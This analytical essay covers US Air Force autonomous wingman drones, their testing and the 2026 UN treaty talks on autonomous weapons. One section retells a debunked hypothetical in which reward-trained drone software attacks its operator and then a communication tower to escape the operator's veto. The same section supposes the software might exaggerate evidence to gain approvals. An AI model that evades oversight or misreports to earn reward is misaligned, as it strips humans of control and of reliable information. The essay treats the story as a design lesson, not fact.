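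David Alexander, the president of General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, blamed the YFQ-42 mishap on inexperience with a new design. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), he said the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but the new fighter autopilot only about 43. He added that "the customer says move quick".

Forty-three flights are too few to establish reliability. If a fault has probability *p* on each flight, and flights are independent, the chance of seeing no fault in *n* flights is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A fault that occurs on almost 7 percent of flights would still have a 5 percent chance of never appearing in 43 flights. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fault occurs on fewer than one flight in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 flights without it. Those flights would also need to resemble combat,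 where an enemy will look for conditions the testers never tried.

The Air Force prefers to find such faults during development. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its fighter programs, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the CCA program was set up to learn even from "failing forward". That is a reasonable policy for testing an uncrewed prototype over a desert, and in this case it exposed a fault the engineers could fix. Mistakes in identifying targets are harder to find this way, because they may not appear until the drone encounters a realistic mix of friendly, hostile and civilian aircraft.

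### The drone that attacked its operator

The most widely repeated story about an Air Force drone defying human control describes a test that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain in 2023. In PolitiFact's account of the story, a simulated drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator gave the final instruction. Its training had rewarded destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator for refusing permission. After being trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

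On June 2 the society published a correction saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* quotes Hamilton as saying, "We've never run that experiment." The correction, which TWZ added to its report *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, still described the scenario as plausible.

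The story's plausibility depends on what the drone is allowed to do when it receives no message. If it may attack unless the operator forbids it, cutting off the operator removes an obstacle, and software rewarded only for destroying missile sites could learn to do that. If it may attack only after receiving approval, destroying the tower would not help it earn the reward. Even then, the same reward could favor software that exaggerated the evidence for a target to get more approvals. The story is useful for thinking about how to design rewards and permissions, but it is not evidence of how any Air Force drone has behaved.

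### Delegating a little at a time

The Air Force's answer to many of these worries is to hand over tasks gradually. "We did not swing for the fences, we went for a base hit," Jobe said of the autonomy work at a 2022 briefing. He said drones could already handle automatic take-off and landing, route and fuel planning, and formation flying fairly well. A pilot could tell a drone to "fly formation off me", and it would follow parameters set in advance. Brigadier General Dale White, then in charge of fighter programs, said at the same briefing that autonomy could mature through repeated improvements, TWZ reported.

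The service is also letting ordinary operators try the aircraft early, as Penney had urged. In April 2026, airmen from its Experimental Operations Unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, flew the YFQ-44A on several sorties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The sorties were meant to refine procedures for deploying and maintaining the drone, so they did not test whether a fighter pilot can supervise one in battle.

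Gradual delegation works well for flying skills because testers can check each one and take it back if it fails. With lethal force, small steps could add up to a large change that nobody clearly decided on. A pilot might first approve an attack on one aircraft, then on a flight of four, then on any hostile aircraft in an area. At that last step, the software would be choosing the targets.

Trevithick reports that Cropsey wants the trial and error to happen in simulators before crews' lives are at stake. Simulators would also be a good place to measure how well pilots supervise drones. Testers could mark a few friendly aircraft as hostile, add more drones with each run, and count how many false targets the pilots approve.

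## The case for a ban and the dispute over speed and escalation

Many campaigners would object to some autonomous weapons even if simulator tests showed that pilots could supervise their drones well. Their statements at the UN concern autonomous weapons in general, so applying them to Skyborg, the XQ-58A Valkyrie or the CCA requires an inference. Some of their arguments apply better than others to an air-to-air drone.

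States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban. The CCW talks have focused on a two-tier proposal that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Article 36 (2025), a British campaign group, judged that this structure had wide support.

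### Whether a machine may decide to kill

The moral objection is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it would choose correctly. Stop Killer Robots (2025), an alliance of campaign groups, wants governments to "reject the automation of killing". The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes a warning that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". According to NOTUS, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the AI provisions in the Senate's defense bill, said that lethal decisions require a conscience, which an algorithm lacks.

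The US government's answer, in a March 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, is that automated targeting can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". If so, requiring a human decision would sometimes lead to more civilian deaths. This is a serious reply, but it would not persuade people who think delegating the decision to a machine is wrong in itself, much as a more accurate sentencing program would not satisfy someone who believes a defendant has a right to a human judge.

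The strength of the moral objection to a wingman drone depends on what the drone attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. A drone that shoots at an enemy fighter would probably fall outside that ban because it is targeting an aircraft, even though the shot may well kill the pilot. The moral objection hardly applies if the enemy aircraft is also uncrewed, but it would apply in full if the Air Force sent the same drone to pick out and bomb soldiers.

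### Compliance with the law of war

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Panama's delegate argued in September 2026 that these principles demand a great deal of human control and reasoning, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The argument is more convincing for judging excessive harm than for distinguishing targets. Telling a fighter from an airliner is a recognition problem, and software may become very good at it. Deciding whether to shoot down a bomber over a town, where the wreckage may kill people, requires weighing civilian harm against military gain, which have no common unit.

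At the same meeting, the ICRC said that people must control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It does not claim that the law always requires hands-on control. It therefore wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as fighter jets. A chartered airliner carrying troops would not qualify, because it is a military target only while it is used that way and may soon be carrying civilians. A wingman drone that attacked only fighters would be among the easier cases, although it would still have to recognize friendly ones.

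Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Russia told a meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to a transcript for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or a machine selects the target. But it does not specify how much testing a commander needs before trusting the software, or how long a drone may hunt for targets without fresh approval, so two states could agree on every legal principle and still field very different weapons.

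Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong motive to reject a drone that might shoot down their own pilots. Their motive is weaker when the errors are rare and would harm only civilians, and weaker still when they are losing a war.

Campaigners have also had a setback on reliability. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked negotiators to restore a passage requiring that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to its users, but the text that states adopted in September has no such requirement.

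### Who answers for a mistake

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes draft language from the talks under which responsibility cannot pass to machines, but adds that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. The Pentagon's rule makes the operator and the chain of command responsible, but does not ensure that they have such control.

Suppose a wingman drone destroys an airliner. The pilot had authorized attacks in an area that intelligence officers had reported free of civilian traffic, the commander had relied on the drone's test results, and the engineers had met their specification. A war crimes prosecutor would normally have to prove intent, or in some courts recklessness. Perhaps none of these people acted with either, so there might be no individual to convict, though the victims' families could still seek compensation from the state.

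Defenders can reply that deaths also go unpunished when humans control the weapons. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people, and no one was prosecuted. This weakens the claim that human control guarantees accountability. Still, investigators could ask the crew what they had seen and why they thought the plane was a fighter. If a drone had selected the target itself, investigators would depend on its records, which is a good reason to want the traceability that the September text leaves out.

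Britain warned negotiators against focusing on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life, because controls during design, testing and planning matter too. Spreading responsibility across these stages would give more people a duty to prevent mistakes, but it might also make it harder to determine who was to blame for one.

### Control that shrinks with each update

Bangladesh's delegate warned in September against letting human involvement become "merely remote or procedural", but some advocates of autonomy favor a similar path. In a paper for CSIS, Bondar and Mande recommend moving people back from the fighting, first to remote-control stations and "eventually onto the loop rather than in it". Portable software of the kind Skyborg pioneered would make this shift easier, since an update could add target selection to an aircraft that the public and Congress had already accepted.

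The usual answer is to review the updates, as Directive 3000.09 already requires for substantial changes to approved autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, calls for a legal review of changes that significantly affect how such a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. It would also bar the weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits, for instance by learning during a mission, without human intervention.

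Both safeguards depend on someone deciding that a change is big enough to matter, and a series of small updates might never reach that threshold. Reviewers could guard against this by comparing each version with the last one they fully reviewed, not the one just before it.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners propose meaningful human control as the remedy for most of these problems. States have never agreed on a definition, but the requirement is meant to set a minimum, which the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not. A weapon that no one could bring under meaningful control would be illegal in all circumstances. Human Rights Watch wants the treaty to prohibit such weapons explicitly, and said in January that this mattered more than which term the treaty used.

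The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 gives a fair idea of what control might involve in practice. Users would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon could carry out alone. They could deactivate it in time, or it would neutralize itself. A person would assess whether an attack was legal, and operators would receive training in the weapon's capabilities and limits.

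Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate said this seemed to require constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. The delegate gave the example of air defense, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could not intervene meaningfully. This is a good objection to continuous supervision, but not to limits on area, time and targets, because a commander can set those before the shooting starts.

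Israel went further, saying that people might exercise judgment through the system's design, its mission plan and the decision to activate it, without supervising every stage. Campaigners can accept that planning is part of control, but they disagree about how restrictive the plan has to be. The draft does not resolve this. It sets no maximum area or duration, as the ICRC acknowledged, so a pilot who released a drone to hunt for ten minutes and one who released it for ten hours could both claim to have complied.

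The negotiators also argued over word order. Earlier drafts called for "human judgement and control", but by September the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old version could suggest continuous human control. Britain also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one kind of control that may be needed. Under the new wording, a geo-fence programmed into a drone might count as control, and a state could more easily argue that the software's own limits provided much of the control required.

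### Deterrence and the fear of falling behind

According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Bondar and Mande, who want the US military to start experimenting now, write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. Their evidence for a Russian lead is less clear, because they write that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can do everything itself, but later that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems".

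Their stronger argument is that jamming can disable drones that depend on an operator. Wingman drones would deter China less if its jammers could neutralize them. This is a good argument for drones that can navigate, evade missiles and finish an attack on a target the pilot has already selected. It justifies letting drones choose their own targets only if jamming would cut them off so often that waiting for pilots to select targets would lose the battle. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the need to survive jamming.

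A treaty that also bound China and Russia would address part of the worry about rivals, but inspectors would struggle to verify it. They could not learn anything about the software by counting aircraft, and a government could change the software after they left.

### Speed and escalation

The argument that autonomous weapons make war more likely combines three causes, which do not all depend on autonomy to the same extent.

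The first concern is speed. Suppose American and Chinese wingman drones are patrolling near each other during a crisis, and both may fire in self-defense without asking. One mistakes a maneuver for an attack and shoots, and the other side's drones shoot back. Several aircraft could be lost before either government knew about the fight, and leaders would then have to decide how to respond to a battle they had not chosen to start. Singapore's point that human intervention is impractical in air defense, where there are only seconds to act, supports both sides here, because those seconds also leave no time for diplomacy.

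Human pilots make hasty mistakes too, and commanders could order a drone to hold its fire even when shot at, because no one aboard would die. That would be much harder to ask of a pilot. Whether autonomy speeds up a crisis therefore depends a good deal on the rules for self-defense. Directive 3000.09's exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles works against such restraint, because it makes drones that shoot back easier to field.

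The second cause is interaction between opposing systems. For example, one side's drones might point their radar at any aircraft within 40 kilometers, while the other side's drones treat ten seconds of radar tracking as preparation for an attack and fire. Each rule might seem sensible to its engineers and pass all of its own side's tests. Together, the rules produce a shot whenever the opposing drones stay within 40 kilometers of each other for ten seconds. Neither side can test the combination beforehand, because each keeps its software secret. Requiring a pilot to approve every shot would interrupt this sequence, provided the pilot had time to question what the drone reported.

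The third cause is that losing a drone does less harm than losing a crewed aircraft. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill people, "which means it's easier for you to go to war". A government may also send a drone where it would not risk a pilot. But when a drone is lost, there is no pilot to avenge or rescue. When the United States lost an F-15E over Iran on April 2, 2026, the operation to recover its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. Each of those aircraft was another chance for a clash, and none would have been needed if the F-15E had been a drone.

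The net effect depends on how many more incidents there are and how dangerous each one is. If drones doubled the number of shootdowns but made each a third as likely to provoke retaliation, retaliation would become less common, since 2 × ⅓ is less than 1. If they quadrupled the number of shootdowns instead, retaliation would become more common. A ban on autonomous targeting would not remove this risk, because shooting down a remotely piloted drone doesn't kill a pilot either. The first two causes are a better reason to keep a person in the loop for each shot.

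### The treaty talks of 2026

The CCW's expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its report by consensus in early September. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but reported that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. They secured the removal of references to design and development, ethical considerations, and any body of law except international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favor of negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

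Support is broader in the UN General Assembly, where 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but no single country can block them. The CCW can produce binding rules, but any party can in effect veto them.

That veto shaped the convention's review conference in November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Ireland, had proposed starting negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. This fits its earlier preference for voluntary commitments,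 such as the political declaration on military AI it issued in 2023, which 58 states had endorsed a year later.

Delegates reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on November 21. They will "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, and an expert group will report in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, though about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners have the stronger argument, because the existing expert group had already spent three years formulating elements of an instrument, and the new mandate does not commit anyone to turning them into law.

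### How a wingman drone would fare

Under the draft elements, a weapon is a lethal autonomous weapon system if it can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. In September the chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, distinguished between a weapon that attacks a formation people have chosen and one that picks its own targets within a class, according to a United Nations transcript. Only the second kind meets the definition. Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction.

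The directive and the UN definition differ over drones that can choose targets but are not supposed to. The directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how they are meant to work, but in den Bosch said the UN definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If a CCA's installed software could select and attack targets alone, the drone would count as autonomous under the UN definition even if the Air Force always required a pilot's order. The December draft also covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, which could include a battle-management program that picks targets for several drones.

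The drone could meet the definition and still be legal. The December draft prohibits autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. A wingman drone that had passed realistic tests would probably be lawful if it attacked only enemy fighters, inside a marked area and for ten minutes, but probably not if it were sent to attack anything it classified as hostile along a busy air route.

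Losing the radio link would not necessarily put the drone in breach either. Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can neutralize itself, so a timer that ended the attack might be enough. It is less clear whether the drone could defend itself autonomously. Turkey said for the record that it understands the text to allow autonomous self-protection within limits a person has already authorized, and the United States could adopt the same reading.

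The duties on human control would also take effect late, only when someone used a weapon. The September text no longer covers design and development, so a program like Skyborg could create software that chose its own targets and move it from one aircraft to another before those duties applied.
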